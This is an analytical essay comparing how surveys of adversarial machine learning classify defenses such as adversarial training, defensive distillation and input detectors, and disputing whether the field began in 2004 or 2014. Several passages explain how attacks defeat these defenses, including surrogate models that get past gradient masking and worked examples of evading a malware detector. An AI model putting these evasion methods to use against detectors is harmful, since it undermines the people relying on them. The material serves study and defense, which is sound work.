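Biggio and Roli divide defenses into reactive ones, which counter past attacks, and proactive ones, which try to prevent future attacks. Their reactive measures include frequent retraining, checks by human experts, and honeypots, which are deliberately vulnerable services that collect new spam and malware. They argue for proactive design but concede that reacting can be more convenient and effective in some applications.

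Yuan and colleagues define "reactive" and "proactive" differently. They call a defense reactive if it detects adversarial examples after the network is built, and proactive if it makes the network more robust before attackers generate adversarial examples. The first definition depends on when the network is built and the second on when attackers act, so a detector added to a finished network before any attack would meet both timing conditions. In practice, they mostly list defenses that change how the network learns as proactive and defenses that work with a finished network as reactive.

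The two surveys therefore give opposite labels to some ordinary cases:

| Case | Biggio and Roli | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A company adds a detector to its finished network before any attack has occurred | Proactive | Reactive |
| A company retrains its network on attacks that it suffered last month | Reactive | Proactive |

Network verification is the clearest example of the problem. A verifier tries to prove that no change to an input within a given limit can alter the network's answer. Yuan and colleagues list verification as reactive, although a designer can do it before releasing the network and without having seen an attack. One verifier, Reluplex, worked only on networks with a few hundred nodes.

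They also make exceptions to their own pattern. They list one method under detection, which is reactive, even though it trains the network with a special loss function to make adversarial examples easier to spot later.

*Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) kept the terms "proactive" and "reactive" but gave them a simpler meaning that has little to do with time. Its proactive defenses try to classify an altered image correctly, and its reactive defenses try to detect it. This is close to Akhtar and Mian's distinction between complete defenses and detection.

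### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the defender trains a model on attacked inputs with their correct labels. Szegedy and colleagues suggested the idea for deep networks. Later researchers wrote it as a problem with two levels:

minimize over w: the average of [the highest L(x + η, y, w) with ‖η‖ ≤ ε]

Here w is the model's parameters, x a training input, y its correct label and L the loss. In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the most harmful change η within the limit ε. In the outer problem, the defender chooses parameters that keep the resulting loss low.

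For a linear classifier, the inner problem can be solved exactly. The strongest attack lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which was 5ε in the three-pixel example. Training against this attack has much the same effect as penalizing large weights. Biggio and Roli cite a proof that the two are equivalent for linear support vector machines, so the defender can penalize large weights instead of simulating attacks, which takes less computation.

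Deep networks have no such shortcut, so the defender runs an attack algorithm during training, and the result depends on the algorithm. Goodfellow's group used the fast gradient sign method and reduced the error rate on altered MNIST digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Kurakin's group altered half the images in each step of adversarial training on ImageNet, and the network resisted one-step attacks but not iterative ones. Madry and colleagues trained against an iterative attack instead. According to Akhtar and Mian, their networks kept about 89% accuracy on MNIST when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 45% with changes of up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

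Akhtar and Mian put versions of adversarial training in all three of their groups. They list the basic version, which they call a "brute-force" strategy, under modified training, and the version by Madry and colleagues under modified networks. They list a version in which a second network generates the perturbations under add-ons, though add-ons are supposed to leave the original network intact. The first two groups inevitably overlap, because any change to the training also changes the network's parameters.

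### Defensive distillation and gradient masking

Distillation began as a way to compress a large network into a small one. In 2016, a group led by Papernot turned it into a defense. The defender trains one network and records the probability it gives to each class for each training image. A second network, with the same architecture, then learns from these probabilities instead of the original labels. A setting called the temperature, T, makes the probabilities less extreme:

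qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the network's score for class i. If the scores for three classes are 10, 5 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of about 99.3%, 0.7% and almost zero. A temperature of 10 gives about 51%, 31% and 19%. Small changes to an image then have less effect on the second network's output.

Yuan and colleagues write that distillation reduced the success rate of one attack "by 0.5% and 5%" on two datasets, but they almost certainly meant "to". Reductions that small would make the defense almost useless, and its inventors had reported a fall from 95% to less than 0.5% on one network.

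Defensive distillation proved ineffective. The SoK, whose first author, Papernot, had helped invent it, classifies it as a form of gradient masking. Many attacks use gradients to find small input changes that have a large effect on the output, and gradient masking tries to block these attacks by making the gradients small. But the model may still misclassify inputs slightly further from the original.

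Suppose a model's confidence in the right label is 0.99 for any input value from 0 to 3 and falls to 0.01 just above 3. At an input of 1 the gradient is zero, so an attacker cannot tell whether to raise or lower the value. The attacker trains a substitute on the model's outputs. The substitute's confidence declines gradually from 0 to 6, which shows that raising the value helps. Both the substitute and the original model misclassify an input of 3.5. Papernot and colleagues conclude that attackers can evade any defense that disrupts the search for adversarial examples but leaves the model's underlying errors in place.

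Biggio and Roli agree that attackers can defeat gradient masking with surrogate models, but they classify this defense as security by obscurity. The category comes from what Barreno and colleagues called "disinformation", in which the defender keeps information from the attacker. Other examples include collecting training data at varied times and places, denying access to the classifier, and randomizing its answers. Papernot and colleagues reject disinformation because it violates a rule that Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for military cryptography in 1883. Under this rule, a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. But the rule permits a secret key. A secret set of test data, which Barreno and colleagues had suggested, is arguably like a key, because the defender can replace it if it leaks.

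Gradient masking fits the obscurity category poorly, because a distilled network's gradients would still be close to zero if its owner published every parameter. Biggio and Roli also say that defenses by obscurity are meant for attackers with limited knowledge, but masking does more to hinder an attacker who has the model and computes its gradients directly, and it fails against one who builds a surrogate.

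They also list penalties on gradient size as security by design, so nearly the same technique appears on both sides of their division. For a linear classifier, the penalty gives real protection. In the three-pixel example, the picture with a score of 9 was at an ℓ2 distance of 3 from the boundary. If training halves the weights and keeps the score at 9, the distance doubles to 6. In a deep network, the gradient describes the model's behavior only very close to an image, so the boundary may be as near as before even when the gradient is small. A tester has to check whether the boundary has moved farther away, because the design of the defense does not guarantee it.

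### Detecting unusual inputs

Some detectors are small networks trained to separate clean images from altered ones. Others reject any input that is too far from the training data, as one of the iCub robot's classifiers did. Feature squeezing compares the network's answer for an image with its answer for a copy that has fewer colors or less detail. If the network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the original but 0.3 and 0.7 for the copy, the differences add up to 1.2, and a detector with a threshold of 1 would reject the image. MagNet, by Meng and Chen, combines detection with repair. It rejects images that are far from the clean ones it learned from and adjusts those that are close before classifying them.

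The four surveys place the three defenses as follows:

| Survey | Adversarial training | Distillation | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | Robustness at inference, against larger perturbations | Robustness at inference, by gradient masking | Only for training data, by removing outliers |
| Biggio and Roli | Proactive, by design | Proactive, by obscurity | Mostly proactive, by design |
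| Yuan and colleagues | Proactive | Proactive | Reactive |
| Akhtar and Mian | Mainly modified training | Modified network | Modified network or add-on |

The SoK has no heading for detectors at test time, but Papernot and colleagues predict that future defenses will need models that are uncertain about inputs far from their training data, and a detector could measure that uncertainty. Biggio and Roli cite MagNet under both design and obscurity, and another detector, SafetyNet, as an example of gradient masking. A single defense can reject unusual inputs, behave randomly and have gradients that don't help an attacker, so these categories are better for describing a defense's features than for sorting defenses into groups.

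### The evaluations of 2017 and 2018

Many researchers had tested their defenses only against existing attacks, but Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner designed new attacks for each defense. In 2017 they broke defensive distillation, and in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* they bypassed ten detection methods. An attacker can get past a detector by searching for an image that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts. According to Yuan and colleagues, slight changes to the objective of Carlini and Wagner's earlier attack were enough to bypass the detectors.

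Attacks defeated many of the defenses that the surveys listed. Yuan and colleagues cite ten studies under detection in their table, and report that Carlini and Wagner had defeated the methods in six of them. Akhtar and Mian add a seventh, MagNet, which failed when the perturbations were slightly larger.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) extended this work in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine recent defenses and found that seven relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker. They broke six of these completely and one partially. Machado and colleagues use their three categories:

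- **Shattered gradients.** The defense includes a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding pixel values. The attacker can compute the gradient as if the rounding were not there.
- **Stochastic gradients.** The defense makes random changes, such as resizing each image by a random amount. The attacker can average the gradient over many random choices.
- **Exploding or vanishing gradients.** The defense applies so many steps in a row that the gradient becomes huge or almost zero.

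Athalye's group classified defenses differently from the surveys. Akhtar and Mian put random resizing under modified input, while Yuan and colleagues put PixelDefend, which moves pixels toward more probable values before classification, under input reconstruction. Athalye's group broke both defenses, which failed for related reasons. A tester can use the group's categories, unlike the surveys', to decide what to try next.

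The adversarial training of Madry and colleagues did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks did not break it. Machado and colleagues nevertheless classify all adversarial training under gradient masking. This is reasonable for training against a one-step attack, which can produce a network with misleading gradients, but it misrepresents the version by Madry and colleagues, which the same survey describes as the most promising defense in the literature.

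The evaluations also made proofs more attractive, since a proof covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Akhtar and Mian describe a method by Raghunathan and colleagues that certified, for one network, that no attack changing the pixels of MNIST digits by at most 0.1 could push the error rate above 35%. Akhtar and Mian list the method under "miscellaneous approaches" and note that such methods took too much computation for larger networks.

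### Sorting by design principles

Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder’s Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, the published version of a talk, organized the subject by ten principles for secure computer systems, based on work that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published in 1975. Six of them show how the scheme works:

| Principle | Meaning | Example in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
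| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse access unless there is a reason to grant it | Withhold predictions when the model's confidence is low |
| Open design | Do not rely on secrecy | Differential privacy follows this principle, and gradient masking does not |
| Economy of mechanism | Keep defenses simple | Adversarial training, which can outperform more elaborate methods |
| Separation of privilege | Require more than one key or party | Combine models trained on independent data, so that poisoning one source does less damage |
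| Least privilege | Give each party only the access it needs | Let a model process encrypted data that its operator cannot read |
| Work factor | Compare the cost of an attack with the attacker's resources | Do not build puzzles to keep out bots if attackers can cheaply hire people to solve them |

Fail-safe defaults also apply to training. A system that keeps learning could use each new batch of data to train a candidate model, test it on separate data, and discard the batch if performance changes too much. An attacker would then have to add poisoned data gradually.

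Papernot does not trust confidence alone as a reason to accept a network's answer, because attackers can raise the network's confidence in a wrong one. In the talk, he describes an alternative that finds the training examples whose representations inside the network are most similar to the input's. If the network labels a sign "speed limit", the system accepts the answer when these examples are all speed limit signs, but can refuse when they are a mixture of speed limit and stop signs.

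The principles are useful for finding gaps in the surveys. For example, "compromise recording" means keeping reliable evidence of an attack, and none of the four surveys has a category for that. Papernot also uses the work-factor principle to ask whether the attacker or the defender has to act first. A defender who removes a backdoor acts after the attacker has planted it, but an owner who hides a watermark in a model to identify stolen copies has to act before the thief, who can then try to remove the watermark.

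The scheme classifies defenses loosely. Adversarial training is its example of a simple mechanism, but the discussion of open design also uses an adversarially trained model to illustrate gradient masking. The principles are also of little help in judging how well a defense works, since a network designed according to all ten can still misread a stop sign.

### From games to worst-case training

Older work on defenses often used game theory. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues built a spam classifier that anticipated the spammer's best response. Later researchers looked for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side has a reason to change. Biggio and Roli discuss these methods in a long paragraph. Papernot and colleagues included such a game in their 2016 preprint but cut it from the 2018 version. Yuan and colleagues mention Dalvi's game only as history, and Akhtar and Mian have no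 category for game-theoretic defenses.

Biggio and Roli give two reasons for caution that help explain the decline. Several of the stricter results assume that each player knows everything about the other, and real attackers may have different goals from those the model assumes. The methods also scale badly, because a defender may need a very large number of simulated attacks to cover inputs with many features.

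Adversarial training keeps the basic idea of a game, in which an attacker raises the loss and a defender lowers it. The game is zero-sum, so the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. A real spammer also cares whether anyone will buy from a message full of disguised words. The older games could account for such concerns, while adversarial training replaces them with a fixed limit on the perturbation. This makes the problem easier to solve but the attacker less realistic.

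The surveys of deep learning also give little space to "disinformation" and to reactive measures such as honeypots. Researchers working with fixed sets of images had no stream of new attacks to react to, though operators of spam filters and malware detectors still face one.

Adversarial training remains a leading defense against small perturbations. NIST's 2025 report lists it as one of three kinds of defense against evasion that have proved resilient, along with formal verification and randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. None of them has solved the problem. Adversarial training is also harder to define for language models, because its search for the most damaging input needs a limit on the attacker's changes.

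## The dispute over when the field began

Dalvi and colleagues published their model of spam filtering as a game in 2004. Many papers on deep networks date the field to 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues published their work on altered images. Biggio and Roli call 2014 a "wrong start date". The dispute affects classification as well as credit, because a researcher who thinks the field began in 2014 has little reason to look at the attack categories proposed in 2006.

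Their argument makes four claims:

1. The altered spam of 2004 and 2005 consisted of adversarial examples.
2. In 2013, Biggio, Corona and others used gradients to evade nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks.
3. The same work already used surrogate models and maximum-confidence attacks.
4. Researchers working on deep networks later found these results again, independently.

### Spam filters and the choice of 2004

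Dalvi and colleagues studied a spammer trying to evade naive Bayes, a simple classifier that combines the evidence from each word. Lowd and Meek followed with two papers in 2005. According to Biggio and Roli, the idea in this early work was to change the words with the largest weights first, so that the spammer needed few changes and the message stayed readable.

Defenses appeared early too. Dalvi's group repeatedly retrained its classifier on simulated attacks, which Biggio and Roli consider much like adversarial training. Before 2010, other researchers proposed spreading a filter's weights more evenly across words. Suppose a filter blocks messages that score 6 or more, and a spam message contains six suspicious words with a total score of 12. If one word weighs 7 and the others 1 each, the spammer only has to disguise that word, but if every word weighs 2, the spammer has to disguise four.

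Altered spam counts as an adversarial example if the definition requires only a deliberate change that fools a model. Yuan and colleagues call small perturbations a premise of adversarial examples, yet they write that Dalvi and colleagues were the first to discuss such examples. They also say that the discussion goes back "decades", although the earliest paper they cite on it was thirteen years old.

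The 2004 starting date is also debatable, because related work came earlier. Biggio and Roli mention work by Matsumoto and colleagues, who fooled fingerprint readers with fake fingerprints made of plastic-like materials. Kearns and Li proved their bound on tampered training data in 1993, which Papernot and colleagues discuss but Biggio and Roli do not cite.

The subtitle of *Wild Patterns*, "Ten Years After the Rise of Adversarial Machine Learning", suggests a third date, around 2007. Researchers held a workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments that year at NIPS, a machine-learning conference. A special issue of the journal *Machine Learning* followed, as did a 2013 workshop at Dagstuhl, a German research center. AISec, a workshop series on artificial intelligence and security, reached its tenth edition in 2017. These meetings are better evidence of an established field than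 any single early paper, because they show that a group of researchers was working on the same problems.

The year 2014 is an especially poor starting date for poisoning. Szegedy and colleagues studied only test-time changes, and Biggio and Roli date the earliest poisoning attacks to 2006–2010. The first attempts they cite to poison deep networks are from 2017.

### The PDF detector that seemed secure

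Around 2010, many researchers thought that nonlinear classifiers might resist evasion better than linear ones. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov tested this idea on a program they had built to detect malicious PDF files using a nonlinear support vector machine. Their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of the malicious files past the detector.

In a passage that Biggio and Roli quote, Šrndić and Laskov admitted that they had no rigorous explanation for this. They guessed that the classifier's nonlinear transformation hid the features that mattered, and that an attacker would find the transformation hard to invert.

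Biggio and Roli explain the result differently. The attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for a nonlinear one. Suppose a detector counts the fonts in a file and computes the score

0.5 − exp(−(x − 5)² / 8)

where x is the number of fonts and a score above zero means "malicious". A malicious file with one font scores 0.36. Against a linear classifier, adding more of a harmless feature always helps, so an attacker might add a hundred fonts. Here that raises the score to 0.5. At one font, however, the slope of the score is about −0.14, so adding a few fonts lowers it. With three fonts the file scores −0.11 and passes, and with five it reaches the lowest possible score, −0.5. The attacker does not have to invert the formula and only needs to know which direction lowers the score.

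Biggio, Corona and others turned this idea into a general attack in their 2013 paper. They searched for the altered input with the lowest score, within a limit on the total change. For malware, they also allowed some feature counts only to increase, because an attacker can usually add harmless content to a malicious file, but removing content may stop it from working.

According to Biggio and Roli, altered inputs made using only a surrogate model were still very likely to fool the target. The group also altered handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and Biggio and Roli describe these as the first adversarial examples on that dataset against nonlinear algorithms.

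Šrndić and Laskov were among the paper's eight authors, so they helped refute their own hypothesis. In 2014 they used the same attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were also vulnerable.

This episode is the strongest practical reason to know the older work. A classifier looked secure because the attack used to test it was unsuitable. Several defenses for deep networks looked secure for the same reason until Carlini and Wagner designed attacks specifically for them in 2017.

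### Which results did later researchers rediscover?

Biggio and Roli drew a timeline with security research on one side and research on deep networks on the other. Dashed lines connect related findings. Four contributions of the 2013 paper have counterparts in later work:

| Contribution in 2013 | Later work on deep networks | What the later work added |
|---|---|---|
| Using gradients to alter an input | Szegedy and colleagues | Changes that people could hardly see, in leading image networks |
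| Taking many steps while staying within a limit | Kurakin and colleagues, 2016 | Tests on ImageNet, and on printed images photographed with a phone |
| Attacking through a surrogate model | The substitute-model attack of Papernot and others | A surrogate trained on labels that the target itself supplied |
| Maximizing confidence in the wrong answer | Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | A way to set the level of confidence, used to break published defenses |

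The evidence for independent rediscovery is strongest for the use of gradients. Biggio and Roli themselves call it a "parallel discovery" by two groups that started from different premises. They credit Ian Goodfellow, one of Szegedy's coauthors, with making the same point in a talk, and thank him for comments on the timeline.

The timeline also makes the order of the two discoveries look clearer than it was. Biggio and Roli date papers by peer-reviewed publication, which puts the paper by Szegedy and colleagues in 2014. But Szegedy and colleagues had posted it in December 2013, the same year the security group's paper came out. Papernot and colleagues fairly call the two papers "concurrent work".

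The second pairing is little evidence for or against either group's originality. Akhtar and Mian report Madry and colleagues' observation that the basic iterative method amounts to projected gradient descent, a standard optimization technique. Both groups needed to minimize a function within a limit, and each could easily have taken the technique from a textbook.

Biggio and Roli describe their 2013 result on surrogate models in two ways. In one passage, they say their paper was the first to show that attacks transfer "between learning algorithms". In another, they say it showed transfer when the attacker trained the same algorithm on different data. The second claim is narrower, and Szegedy and colleagues also reported that kind of transfer in 2013. Biggio and Roli count a 2005 paper by Lowd and Meek among the pioneering black-box attacks, so querying a target was not new in 2016. Still,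 using the target's answers to train a substitute for a deep network went beyond the 2013 experiment.

The last pairing supports the claim that the idea was already known, but similar methods alone cannot show that Carlini and Wagner arrived at it independently.

Biggio and Roli's evidence that others believe in the 2014 date is also indirect. They cite eleven papers that accept it "implicitly", eight of them in computer security. Papernot and McDaniel coauthored five of those eight. Yet in the SoK, Papernot and colleagues build their threat model on the work of Barreno, Huang and others, so both men knew the older literature by 2016. They may have left this history out of the five papers without believing that the field began in 2014.

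Biggio and Roli have a stronger case against one of the eleven papers, a 2017 paper on evading malware detectors based on deep networks. They complain that it treats the threat as new. They had attacked learning-based malware detectors four years earlier, so the application was the same and only the type of model had changed.

### What was new in the work of Szegedy and colleagues

Szegedy and colleagues were studying what deep networks learn, and had not expected the changes to be almost invisible. According to Akhtar and Mian, this also surprised other people in computer vision because many of them were coming to believe that distances between a deep network's internal features matched how different two images look to a person. If so, two images that looked the same should have had nearly the same features and received the same label. The spam attacks had contradicted no comparable belief,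 because nobody thought a word-counting filter read like a person.

Yuan and colleagues point out that the 2013 attack allowed more freedom to change the data, and that a person could easily distinguish the altered digits. This is a good reply to anyone who considers the two discoveries identical, but a weaker one to Biggio and Roli's main argument, because an attacker who wants to get malware past a detector doesn't need to make the change invisible.

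Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, also suggest that before 2014 researchers mostly attacked systems whose purpose was security, such as spam filters and virus detectors, and afterward asked whether any use of machine learning was secure. This change explains much of the field's growth, because far more people build image classifiers than spam filters. The 2013 work on handwritten digits is an exception, though it was a demonstration by a group mainly concerned with malware.

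Serban and colleagues also write, correctly, that the early taxonomy of Barreno and others did not include the idea of a minimal perturbation. But Biggio and Roli list "minimum-distance evasion" among the contributions of 2004 and 2005. Spammers already had a reason to change as few words as possible. The new finding was that the smallest change to an image could be too small for a person to notice.

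### The reviewers' own work

Biggio and Roli had a stake in the outcome, since their timeline centers on their own 2013 paper. At least one of them is an author or editor of 32 of the 125 works they cite, about a quarter.

This does not explain how much older work they cite. Of the 125 items, 53 date from before 2014, and only 12 of those 53 are their own. If all their own work were removed, 41 of the remaining 93 items would still predate 2014, a slightly larger share. Other reviewers also support their place in the history. Yuan and colleagues credit the 2013 group with the first gradient-based approach to making adversarial examples, and the SoK cites the same paper alongside the one by Szegedy and colleagues.

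Papernot and colleagues divide the credit most precisely. They say that Szegedy's group coined the term "adversarial example" and was the first to find that imperceptible changes misled a wide range of models, including the most accurate image networks. Their grid lists the 2013 security paper under white-box attacks that seek any wrong output and the Szegedy paper under white-box attacks that seek a chosen one. This difference partly reflects the applications, because a malware detector has only two classes. Under black-box attacks, the grid lists the Szegedy paper for both goals.

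### Counting the older references

The reference lists of the four surveys contain very different amounts of older work:

| Survey | References | Dated before 2014 | Share | Older works on attacks against learning systems, or defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues, 2018 | 115 | 46 | 40% | About 16 |
| Biggio and Roli | 125 | 53 | 42% | About 35 to 40 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 146 | 19 | 13% | 8 |
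| Akhtar and Mian | 195 | 18 | 9% | 0 |

The last column requires some judgment, for example about whether to count a survey of image spam. It leaves out the paper by Szegedy and colleagues, which Yuan and colleagues date to 2013 and the other three surveys date to 2014.

The overall shares don't reliably show how much of the field's history a survey covers. The SoK and *Wild Patterns* have almost the same share, but the SoK's older items include general textbooks and Kerckhoffs's 1883 article on military cryptography. The 19 older items in Yuan and colleagues include a Spider-Man film, cited for its line about great power and great responsibility.

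Even the narrower count does not show how a survey uses a source. Papernot and colleagues leave out Dalvi's 2004 paper, but they take the idea of exploratory attacks from Barreno and colleagues and cite the early spam attacks by Lowd and Meek. They call the field "nascent" and a "new area of research". These descriptions suit their argument that the field still lacks a science, though the taxonomy they build on was already ten years old when they posted the 2016 preprint.

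Yuan and colleagues cite half as many older works on attacks, but discuss them in a separate section. They explain that attackers once had to know which features a designer had chosen, while deep networks usually take raw data such as pixels. They also say that the older research paid less attention to people, which is only partly fair, because a spam message has to stay readable to persuade its recipient to buy anything.

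Akhtar and Mian's survey mentions no attack on a learning system before the work of Szegedy and colleagues, who in its words "first discovered" this weakness of deep neural networks. That is accurate for deep networks in image classification. The survey covers only deep learning in computer vision, which also explains why it gives little space to spam filters. But it cites recent attacks on malware detectors, which are outside computer vision, without citing the earlier ones. It also cites older work on other subjects, including a 1989 paper on reading handwritten zip codes.

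### A later history

In a 2020 survey of adversarial examples in object recognition, Serban and colleagues also date the first publication on adversarial machine learning to 2004 and agree that papers on deep networks seem unaware of the earlier research. They cite *Wild Patterns* for this account, so their agreement shows that its argument had spread but does not independently confirm the date.

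Serban and colleagues argue that researchers who overlook the older work lose sight of threat modeling, so they include a threat model in their own survey. They use "targeted" only for attacks that seek a particular wrong label. They treat the attacker's choice of inputs, which Biggio and Roli call attack specificity, as a separate question and set it aside because most adversarial examples involve a change made for one particular input. Their survey therefore acknowledges the history from 2004 but leaves out one of the three axes of 2006 when it classifies attacks.
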